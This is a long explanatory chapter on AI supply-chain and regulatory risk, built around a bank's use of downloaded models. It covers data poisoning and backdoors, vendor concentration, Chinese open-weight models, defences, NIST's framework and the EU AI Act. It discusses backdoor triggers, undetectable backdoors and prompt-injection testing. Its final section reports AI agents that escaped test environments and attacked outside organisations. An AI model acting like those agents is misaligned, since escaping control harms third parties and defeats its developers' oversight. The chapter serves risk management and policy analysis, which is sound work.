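Their language-model experiments covered only two small models and mostly used a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights of one model, the German usually disappeared in later rounds. But the finding is still a problem for a bank that checks each delivery of data separately. A contractor's conversations might seem harmless in a trial run, then create a backdoor when the bank mixes them with its own conversations in the same format. The bank should therefore test the model it trained on the final mixture. It could also remove anything that marks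 the source, such as the contractor's standard greeting, a precaution that Clarke and colleagues suggest but haven't tested.

### When many firms depend on one supplier

A supplier's failure is worse for society when it hits many customers at once. If 100 banks each have their own fraud detector with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, on average one bank a year has a failure, and the others can help its customers. If all 100 rent the same detector, with the same chance of failing, each bank still has one failure per century on average, but it happens to all of them on the same day.

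*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulated such an event with invented data for 60 AI vendors and 220 banks. The most connected vendor served 194 of the banks. In the simulation, a compromised vendor disrupts its customers, and the worst-affected banks pass losses on to other banks. An attack on one of the most critical vendors disrupted 128 banks at the peak, on average, and about eight failed. An attack on a mid-ranking vendor disrupted 71 banks, and an attack on a minor one disrupted 12. When ten minor vendors failed together, only about 27 banks were in trouble.

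These figures depend heavily on an assumption about how attacks spread. In each time step, a compromised vendor has a 10% chance of infecting each vendor that shares a bank with it, and an 18% chance of recovering. Vendors share banks with 41 others on average, so one compromised vendor would at first infect about 0.10 × 41/0.18 ≈ 23 others, which makes the attack more contagious than measles. At the peak, 43 of the 60 vendors were compromised. Leytes doesn't offer evidence that attacks spread between AI vendors this easily, and warns against treating any of the results as a forecast.

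When many organizations depend on the same supplier, its failure can do damage without this kind of contagion. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at banks and airlines, though the fault never spread to another supplier.

A bank that runs downloaded weights can keep working if the publisher has an outage or goes out of business. But the bank's model still shares the original model's weaknesses with every other adapted version, so an attacker who finds a reliable prompt injection for the original can try it on all of them.

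### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Many of the most downloaded models are Chinese. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use them. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the US, including one in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash has spent at least $5,000 on each of 25 Chinese model families it has deployed. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from Moonshot. This became public only after an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model.

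The chairmen's foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that the models are worse because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. They also warn that Chinese developers answer to Beijing, and that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

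Companies that use the models mostly talk about cost. The founder of the start-up Lindy said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that the company's bill from Anthropic had exceeded its payroll, and that DeepSeek was "10x cheaper". Mozilla's technology chief said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Another reason is privacy, because a company that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send its data to anyone. One user gave Fortune (2026) this reason in July, but put the hardware cost at $30,000.

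American alternatives are also scarce. In August, Fortune (2026) cited Hugging Face's finding that the largest and most capable open model had come from a Chinese laboratory in almost every month of 2026. The chairmen agree that US developers don't yet match the Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility.

The dispute involves several risks, and the evidence for them varies:

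- **Data going to China.** The committees accept that running the models in the US substantially reduces this risk.
- **Dependence.** DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, which is part of a larger system, could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. That is much easier than replacing radio equipment on thousands of towers. A company can also keep using weights it has already downloaded if the terms for newer versions change.
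- **Hidden behaviour.** Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) says the report cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This is a real defect with something like a trigger. It could be a side effect of training a model to avoid those topics, so it doesn't prove that anyone planted it.
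- **Help for attackers.** The foreword says that someone broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn with a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. But attackers can download these models whatever the banks do, so restricting which models a bank may use would not prevent such attacks.

*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, quotes experts who called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise American companies' costs. The risks could be real whatever the inquiry's motive, but the point about costs is hard to dispute.

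The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The case for disclosure is strong because Cursor's customers couldn't weigh a risk they didn't know about. A ban is easiest to justify where a foreign government would have a reason to use a backdoor, such as in defence or a power grid, and harder to justify for a model that summarises complaints about holiday flats. A bank's assistant falls in between, and how much it can do with account records probably matters more than where its weights came from.

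### What each defence misses

Six kinds of control deal with third-party components, and each leaves some threats uncovered.

| Defence | What it helps with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Tracing a model or dataset to its source | False or missing entries; poison in a source that is correctly recorded |
| Model signing | Replaced or altered files | Anything wrong before the publisher signed; a stolen signing key |
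| Bill of materials for AI | Finding every system that contains a faulty part | Flaws nobody has discovered; parts the supplier left out |
| Scanning | Known malicious code in files and packages | Backdoors in the weights; new ways of hiding code |
| Acceptance tests | Poor performance, bias, changes between versions | Backdoors whose trigger isn't in the tests |
| Contract terms | Notice of changes and incidents; compensation | Attacks the supplier doesn't notice; free models with no contract |

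To sign a model, the publisher computes a short fingerprint of every file and signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key. The bank recomputes the fingerprints and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If one weight has changed, its file's fingerprint no longer matches, but signing reveals the change only if somebody checks. The Open Source Security Foundation released a tool for signing models in April 2025. Gu and colleagues found in 2017 that the published fingerprint of one popular model didn't match its file, and none of the users who had commented on the model mentioned it.

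A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components, and two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. If researchers discovered a backdoor in the assistant's parent model, the bank could search its lists and find out within minutes which systems contain that model. However, these lists depend on what suppliers disclose. Before an outsider identified Cursor's base model, a bill of materials would have helped a customer identify it only if Anysphere had listed it.

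No scanner can reliably find backdoors in weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can add a backdoor that no practical number of queries will reveal. For some simple models, even inspecting the weights doesn't reveal it. The proof applies to a skilled attacker who controls the training, so scanners may still catch cruder backdoors.

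Acceptance tests are also unlikely to find a trigger by chance. If the trigger is one of a billion equally likely phrases, 100,000 random test messages have a 0.01% chance of including it. Tests are much better at detecting changes made by a hosted provider. The bank can send the same few hundred questions every night and investigate if the answers shift, but it has to allow for small differences, because many models answer the same question slightly differently each time.

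A contract can require the provider of a hosted model to give notice before changing the model, keep the old version available for several months and report security incidents. The publisher of a free model usually offers no such terms. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer.

If a backdoor gets past all six, the bank has to rely on the same limits that contain prompt injections, such as restricted access to account records.

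### What NIST and the EU AI Act say about the value chain

In NIST's Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1, the recommended actions most relevant to suppliers fall into three groups, with identifiers from NIST's general risk-management framework:

- **Choosing and contracting with suppliers (GV-6.1).** Organisations should assess suppliers according to the intended use, keep a list of approved ones, check them against databases of incidents and vulnerabilities, and include a right to evaluate their processes in contracts.
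- **Preparing for a supplier's failure (GV-6.2).** They should document where they rely too heavily on third-party data, plan their response to incidents, monitor third-party systems in use and test fallbacks, which may include doing the work by hand. Contracts should assign liability and require notice of serious incidents.
- **Testing what they receive (MG-3.1).** They should test for data poisoning and malware, among other risks, and assess a model again after fine-tuning it.

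NIST's advice to reassess a model after fine-tuning fits well with the evidence Clarke and colleagues published two years later. The profile gives no method for testing for poisoning, and no known method is reliable.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act determines who is responsible when several companies contribute to a high-risk system. A company becomes the provider, with all the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the bank bought a finished chatbot and used it to score loan applicants, the bank would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would then have to give the bank information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

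Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models. It is unclear how a bank would get such an agreement from a publisher that only posts a model's weights online.

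Article 53 applies to companies that release general-purpose models, like the one behind the bank's assistant. They must:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training

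The first two duties don't apply to models with a free and open-source licence and public weights, unless the model is capable enough to pose systemic risk. The bank may therefore have no right to documentation for the kind of model it downloaded. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines define open-source licences narrowly, excluding those that restrict use above a certain number of users. A publisher that adopts such a licence, as some Chinese developers may have done, would lose the exemption.

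The bank could also become the provider of a general-purpose model by modifying one. The guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and fine-tuning on several thousand conversations uses far less. The public training summary won't help the bank find poisoned data, because it describes sources in broad terms and 250 bad documents could be hidden among hundreds of millions.

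## The NIST risk management framework

A bank that knows what could go wrong with a downloaded model still has to decide who deals with each problem, what to test and when to stop using the model. The best-known American guide to these decisions is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*. Congress called for it in a 2020 law, and NIST published it in January 2023 after three workshops and two public drafts.

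An appendix to the framework lists problems that, according to NIST, earlier frameworks could not handle adequately, including harmful bias, evasion, model extraction, membership inference, the complex attack surface of AI systems, and models trained elsewhere and then fine-tuned for a new purpose. The framework describes how to run an organisation so that somebody looks for such problems, measures them and decides what to do, but it doesn't explain how to prevent any of them.

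### Four functions

The core of the framework is 72 short statements called subcategories, each describing a result an organisation should achieve. NIST's *AI RMF Core* sorts them into four functions. For example, the subcategory Govern 1.6 is about keeping an inventory of AI systems.

| Function | Subcategories | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | Laws, the organisation's goals, the amount of risk its leaders will accept | Policies, named roles, training, an inventory of systems, plans for a supplier's failure |
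| Map | 18 | Those policies, plus facts about the system's purpose, users, components and the people it affects | A description of the system and its setting, a list of possible impacts, a first decision on whether to go ahead |
| Measure | 22 | The risks found under Map | Test results, the methods behind them, a list of risks that nobody could measure |
| Manage | 13 | The mapped and measured risks, plus the available money and staff | A ranking of risks, a response to each, a record of residual risk, plans for monitoring, incidents and shutdown |

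Govern applies throughout. NIST expects most organisations to begin with Govern, continue with Map, and then move between Measure and Manage, repeating the process as things change. If monitoring showed that customers had begun asking the bank's assistant for debt advice, staff would have to return to Map because their description of the assistant's purpose would be out of date.

The subcategories are brief. Measure 2.11, which covers all of harmful bias, calls only for staff to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. It doesn't mention equalised odds, predictive parity or any other fairness metric. An online companion, the Playbook, suggests ways to achieve each subcategory's outcome, but these are optional too.

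### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

Most of the Measure function consists of checking a system against seven characteristics:

- valid and reliable: it does its intended job, and keeps doing it
- safe: it doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from the unexpected
- accountable and transparent: people can find out about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for them
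- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means
- privacy-enhanced: it protects people's control over information about themselves
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, since a credit model that can't predict defaults is useless even if it protects privacy and its outputs are well explained.

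The characteristics can conflict. NIST gives the example of privacy techniques that reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can then affect fairness. The bank would face this conflict if it used differential privacy, which could make its credit model less accurate for recent immigrants. Staff who follow the framework will measure both effects and record the conflict, but they won't learn which to prefer. NIST says that the choice depends on the values at stake, and that the organisation should make it openly and be able to justify it.

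### A voluntary framework without thresholds

The framework is voluntary, and organisations that use it may choose which categories to apply. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its aims. Measure 2.6 requires a system's remaining safety risk to stay within that tolerance, which each organisation sets for itself.

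Two banks can both follow the framework and make different decisions about the same assistant. Suppose each bank tests it and finds that 2% of prompt injections succeed. A bank that had set its limit at 5% would launch the assistant, while one that had set its limit at 0.5% would not.

NIST is firmer about extreme cases. If severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, development and use should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. But the organisation decides whether its case is that serious.

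NIST has good reason to leave out numerical limits, since an error rate that is harmless in a film recommender could kill people in a hospital. It tells organisations to follow the limits that laws or their own industry already set. But a supplier's claim to follow the framework means little unless the supplier also discloses its limits and test results.

### One risk through all four functions

The bank's assistant could inherit several flaws from the model it was built on: unequal treatment of customers, vulnerability to injections that work on the original model, and a backdoor. The example below applies the framework using invented figures.

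The bank begins under Govern with rules for all outside models. Its supplier policy (Govern 6.1) requires a known publisher and a fingerprint check on every file. A contingency plan (Govern 6.2) lets employees and a simple menu take over within an hour if a model fails. The directors set limits on risk in a signed statement (Govern 1.3). They allow an expected loss of up to $25,000 a year from inherited flaws, and a gap of up to one percentage point in how often the assistant grants the same request to customers from different groups. One executive takes responsibility for the launch decision (Govern 2.3), and staff add the model to the inventory (Govern 1.6).

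Under Map, staff write down what the assistant is for (Map 1.1). In the first design, it answers questions, sends statements and decides whether to waive overdraft fees. Staff list its components, including the original model's version and licence, with the legal and technical risks of each (Map 4.1) and any controls already in place (Map 4.2). They then estimate the likelihood and size of each harm (Map 5.1), using public incident reports and experience with similar systems where they can. The expected losses come to $100,000 a year, four times the limit. Staff record this work in a system description, a component list and a risk register. Their first decision is to keep building the assistant but not to launch it.

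In Measure, staff first choose tests, starting with the most significant risks (Measure 1.1). For security (Measure 2.7), they replay 500 injections known to work on the original model, and 40 still make the assistant request a forbidden action. For bias (Measure 2.11), they send 1,000 pairs of fee-waiver requests that differ only in the customer's name. In 45 pairs, the assistant grants only the request with a majority-group name, and in 15 it grants only the other. The approval rates therefore differ by 3 percentage points, which is over the limit. Colleagues who didn't build the assistant check the results (Measure 1.3).

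The backdoor is harder to measure, because no test can reliably find one. Measure 1.1 requires staff to document the risks they cannot measure, so they record that a scan found no malicious code in the files and that a hidden trigger remains possible. NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk doesn't make it high or low. Without this entry, an executive might assume there is no backdoor because the test report doesn't mention one.

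Under the Manage function, an organisation can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a serious risk (Manage 1.3). The bank avoids most of the bias risk by using a written rule instead of the assistant to decide fee waivers, the kind of non-AI alternative that organisations should consider under Manage 2.1. It mitigates the other two risks by limiting the assistant to one customer's records per conversation and requiring an employee to approve emails to new addresses. When staff repeat the test, the records limit blocks 37 of the 40 injections that succeeded earlier, and the other three wait for approval.

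| Inherited flaw | Estimate under Map | Estimate after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | 10% × $300,000 = $30,000 | 2% × $50,000 = $1,000 |
| Injection that works on the original model | 5% × $1 million = $50,000 | 1% × $200,000 = $2,000 |
| Backdoor | 0.5% × $4 million = $20,000 | 0.5% × $200,000 = $1,000 |
| Total per year | $100,000 | $4,000 |

The 0.5% chance of a backdoor is a guess. The controls didn't lower that chance, but they made the guess less important. If the true chance were 5%, the remaining total would be $13,000, still within the limit, whereas without the controls the backdoor alone would account for $200,000.

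The executive approves the launch (Manage 1.1) and accepts the remaining risk in writing (Manage 1.4). Afterwards, an engineer follows news about the original model and repeats the tests whenever the bank changes versions (Manage 3.2). A shutdown procedure lists who can switch the assistant off and when they should do so (Manage 2.4). This stage produces a treatment plan, a signed acceptance, a monitoring log and the shutdown procedure.

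This pass used 19 of the 72 subcategories. It helped by making the bank write down a danger it couldn't test for and name someone responsible for it. But a careless bank could have estimated the chance of a backdoor at 0.001%, tested five injections instead of 500, and produced the same set of documents.

### How profiles adapt the framework

A profile applies the framework to a particular setting. It can cover one use, such as hiring, or something that many industries share, such as large language models or buying cloud services. A NIST presentation contrasts a single bank's use of face recognition for new customers with a profile for financial lending as a whole.

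Organisations can also write a profile of their current practice and another of their target, then compare them. For Manage 3.2, the bank might record in its current profile that nobody monitors the original model after download, and in its target profile that a named engineer should review it monthly. The bank can then estimate the cost of closing the gap and decide how soon to do it. NIST does not prescribe a template for profiles, so outsiders may find it hard to compare different banks' profiles.

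The main published example is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1. Besides its twelve risks, it contains just over 200 suggested actions, each filed under the subcategory it supports. They are much more specific than the core:

- Under Govern 1.3, set minimum levels of performance that a system must reach before anyone approves it.
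- Under Measure 2.7, have testers attack the system with methods such as prompt injection, data poisoning, membership inference and model extraction.
- Under Measure 2.11, compare how well the system serves different groups and how it allocates services and resources among them.
- Under Manage 2.4, set criteria for switching a system off, and a procedure for reporting to senior staff when it meets them.
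- Under Manage 4.3, review each incident afterwards to check that the response worked.

The law firm DLA Piper (2024) highlighted the profile's advice on testing by simulated attack and on incident response teams, which would step in if, for example, a system fell below its minimum levels for bias or accuracy. The profile therefore goes further than the core by advising organisations to have thresholds, although they still choose the numbers.

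The profile's actions mainly address the four subjects that NIST's working group focused on: governance, tracing where content came from, testing before launch and disclosing incidents. NIST also limited the profile to risks for which it saw evidence in mid-2024. The bank could use the advice on simulated attacks for its assistant, but it would have to design its own tests for newer problems, such as false information planted in an agent's long-term memory.

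The profile also leaves open when a difference between groups counts as harm. Suppose employees used to waive 50% of overdraft fees for everyone, and the assistant waived 61% for one group and 58% for another. Both groups would be better off than before, though unequally. NIST acknowledges that people disagree about the right baseline in such cases, and most of its examples involve someone who is clearly worse off than they would have been without AI. The bank would have to rely on its own one-point limit.

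President Biden ordered the profile in 2023, in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. NIST did not withdraw the profile. In May 2026, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, still listed a generative AI profile among the framework's supporting resources.

### Security guidance around the framework

Under Measure 2.7, an organisation should evaluate security, but the measure lists no protections. NIST has been preparing more detailed documents that could fill this gap, although two of the three described below build on its older cybersecurity work.

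| Document | What it builds on | What it adds | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Priorities for AI security | Preliminary draft; comments closed on 30 January 2026 |
| Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) | SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls | Controls chosen and adjusted for particular uses of AI | In development in January 2026 |
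| Critical-infrastructure profile | AI RMF | Guidance for services such as energy and finance | Concept note in September 2026 |

The Cyber AI Profile covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) that the profile keeps the structure of the Cybersecurity Framework and adds AI-specific considerations and proposed priorities to each subcategory. A bank that already organises its security work around that framework could extend its existing records instead of starting again.

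An overlay is more concrete. For example, SP 800-53 includes a least privilege control, and an overlay for agents could explain how to apply it to a model that reads emails and requests account records. Crowell & Moring list planned overlays for adapting and using generative AI, for using and fine-tuning predictive AI, and for agents. The bank would probably need all three, the predictive AI overlay for its credit model and the other two for its assistant.

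The critical-infrastructure profile is at an earlier stage. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last updated on 30 September 2026, lists only a concept note for it. The US government classes finance as a critical-infrastructure sector, so the finished profile could apply to banks.

All these documents are guidance, but organisations that ignore them could face consequences. Crowell & Moring expect that regulators, federal agencies and people suing a company may use the Cyber AI Profile to judge whether the company's security was reasonable.

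### Arguments for and against the approach

The *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* entry emphasises a common language and a structure that organisations can adapt to different uses. If the bank, its auditor and a software supplier all use the framework, they will understand a question about Manage 3.2 in the same way. Flexibility also helps the framework last, because a detailed set of tests from January 2023 would have been of little use for assessing agents that send email and remember earlier conversations.

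Critics can object that this flexibility makes it easy to follow the framework only on paper. NIST partly concedes the point, saying that using the framework alone won't create the right incentives and that effective risk management depends on commitment from senior leaders. It adds that smaller organisations may face different challenges from large ones. For example, a lender with six employees may struggle to keep the records described above, even if it uses the same model as a bank with a compliance department.

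Another weakness is that the framework leaves responsibilities unclear. NIST says that everyone involved in building and using a system shares responsibility for making it trustworthy. In the bank's case, that includes a publisher that posted the model's weights online for free and has no contract with the bank. If someone found a backdoor, the framework wouldn't determine whether the publisher or the bank had to warn other users. After its May 2026 workshop on incidents, NIST listed subjects for future work, including clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users, and an update to its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

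The lack of thresholds seems more serious in some industries than in others. A bank can take its limits from lending law and its supervisors, which is how NIST meant the framework to work. A company that sells a companion chatbot may have few outside limits to adopt, so it can set its own at whatever level its product already meets.

### The revision

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework. NIST's *Executive Summary* notes that this included removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The White House presented the removals as part of an effort to protect free speech and keep what it called social engineering out of AI.

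The deletions affect less of the core than one might expect from the political argument, because none of its 72 subcategories mentions misinformation or climate change. The closest to either is Measure 2.12, which covers the environmental impact of training and running models. The Generative AI Profile does mention misinformation, in its discussion of risks to information integrity.

Diversity is a larger part of the core. The Govern 3 category covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and its first subcategory, Govern 3.1, calls for diverse teams to inform decisions about risk. Map 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who describe a system's context. Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, contains none of the words the plan singled out, so NIST could keep that subcategory and still carry out the instruction.

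One argument for the deletions is that a measurement agency should stay out of political disputes. Officials can be wrong about what is false, and guidance against misinformation may encourage companies to suppress lawful speech. Hiring policy is also separate from whether a model works.

The argument against removing the language on diversity is NIST's own reason for including it, that people with different backgrounds notice different problems. If everyone on the bank's team has a long credit history, nobody may think to ask how the model treats recent immigrants. Removing the language could also lead companies to treat bias as a lower priority, even if the requirement to test for it remains.

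Measure 2.11 probably matters more to the bank's customers than Govern 3.1, because a test with matched names will show a three-point gap no matter who runs it. But someone first has to decide that the test is worth running.

In its announcement of 9 December 2026, NIST describes the draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 as the successor to version 1.0, and the accompanying diagram shows the same four functions. The version number suggests a substantial revision, because under NIST's 2023 numbering rule the first digit changes only for major revisions.

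An organisation that has used version 1.0 can check the draft for changes to Measure 2.11 on bias and Measure 2.7 on security. It can also check whether the draft addresses agents, which no subcategory in version 1.0 covers specifically. The final version may number the subcategories differently, but the bank's existing records should remain usable if staff copy the wording of each subcategory next to its number.

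## Legal duties and bank supervision

The law doesn't require banks to follow NIST's framework. The EU's AI Act legally requires much of the same work for some systems, and authorities can fine a provider that neglects it. US bank regulators rely mainly on guidance they don't enforce and on examiners who ask banks how they control their systems.

### Which systems the EU treats as high-risk

The AI Act classifies systems by their purpose, so a simple formula can face stricter rules than a large language model. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice, and elections.

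Annex III lists credit scoring under essential services. The entry covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, so it includes the bank's credit model but not a model that scores companies. It also excludes fraud detection. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose little risk, such as those that only prepare paperwork for a human decision, but never a system that profiles people. A credit model profiles people by definition, because it automatically evaluates their finances.

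In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines that put some uses of logistic regression, the method behind the bank's model, outside the Act's definition of an AI system. Relying on them would be risky for the bank because the passage concerns models that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, the guidelines don't bind courts, and the legislators named credit scoring explicitly.

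The customer assistant would become high-risk only if the bank gave it such a purpose, for example judging which customers could afford a loan.

### The cycle in Article 9

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a documented risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. The duty covers only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Wrongly refusing someone a loan can therefore count as a risk, but the bank's losses on bad loans do not.

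Suppose that 200 recent immigrants who would repay a loan apply to the bank each year. The cycle could run as follows:

1. **Identify.** Staff list the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the model as intended. One is that it mistakes a short credit history for a sign of unreliability.
2. **Estimate and evaluate.** In a trial where the bank lends to everyone, staff find that the model would have refused 30% of these good payers, or 60 people a year. They must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as loan officers applying a score built for car loans to mortgages.
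3. **Treat.** The provider must first reduce the risk through design, as far as is technically feasible. Adding records of rent payments cuts the wrongful refusals to 30. Next come controls on the risk that remains, so an employee reviews refusals of people with short histories and approves 10 of the 30. Finally, the provider gives users information and, where appropriate, training. Here, loan officers learn that the score is less reliable for newcomers.
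4. **Test.** Before launch, staff test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they chose in advance.
5. **Repeat.** Data from actual use can reveal new risks, and the process starts again.

The thresholds are hard to apply to small groups. Suppose the bank had set a limit of 12% on wrongful refusals in this group. The system now wrongly refuses 20 of 200 people, or 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 15%. With 2,000 people, the range would narrow to between 8.7% and 11.3%, and the bank could be fairly confident of meeting its limit. But the bank would need ten years to receive that many applications, so it would have to pool data with other lenders or admit that its test is inconclusive.

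The provider must judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Neither Article 9 nor NIST's framework sets an acceptable level, but an authority can ask to see the bank's reasoning under Article 9 and reject it.

The provider of a credit-scoring model checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database. It does not need outside approval before launch. The national financial supervisor can normally inspect the system afterwards, and the bank may combine the Article 9 process with the risk procedures it already follows under banking law.

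### Harmonised standards and the new dates

A provider can reduce its legal risk by following a harmonised standard, a European standard that the Commission has requested for use with a particular law. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to it has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements that the standard covers. An authority that thinks the bank has broken Article 9 would then have to show why, and the bank would not have to prove its compliance from scratch.

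A standard on risk management would not create a presumption of conformity with the data requirements of Article 10 or the robustness requirements of Article 15 unless it also covered them. ISO/IEC standards create the presumption only if Europe adopts them through this procedure.

Delays in writing the standards helped postpone the law's high-risk duties. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason was to give companies access to standards and guidelines before those duties begin. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them, took effect on 27 July 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* quotes the amended timetable, and the National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses whose duties now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026.

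| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and most of the bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including credit scoring |
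| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The Omnibus also removed the Commission's duty to impose a compulsory template for the plans by which providers monitor their systems in use. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Providers still need a plan, and the bank would have three months to adapt its own to the guidance.

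A transitional rule in Article 111 could further delay the bank's duties. A high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining the credit model on newer loans would count as such a change. If it does, a bank could avoid the duties by launching early and leaving the model unchanged, although the model would then become less accurate as the economy changed.

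### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind the bank's assistant. Article 53 requires providers to document these models, with some exceptions for open-source models. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the class because of its capabilities.

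Providers of these models must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The voluntary Code of Practice explains how a provider can meet these duties. For example, it sets a five-day deadline for the first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission and the member states judged the Code adequate in August 2025, so signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. However, following the Code doesn't create the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would. A provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

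Breaking a commitment in the Code is not itself an offence. The Commission would have to show a breach of the Act, although it must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code in 2025.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

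### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns AI agents that escaped their developers' test environments in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the model repository. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she didn't name the companies. The requests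 covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

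Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exclusion is sensible because a developer can't study dangerous behaviour without allowing some of it in a controlled setting.

The Commission could point out that the exclusion doesn't apply if the model was already on the market when the test took place. It could also point out that the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and that the agents reached real organisations. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which doesn't fit an accidental escape well.

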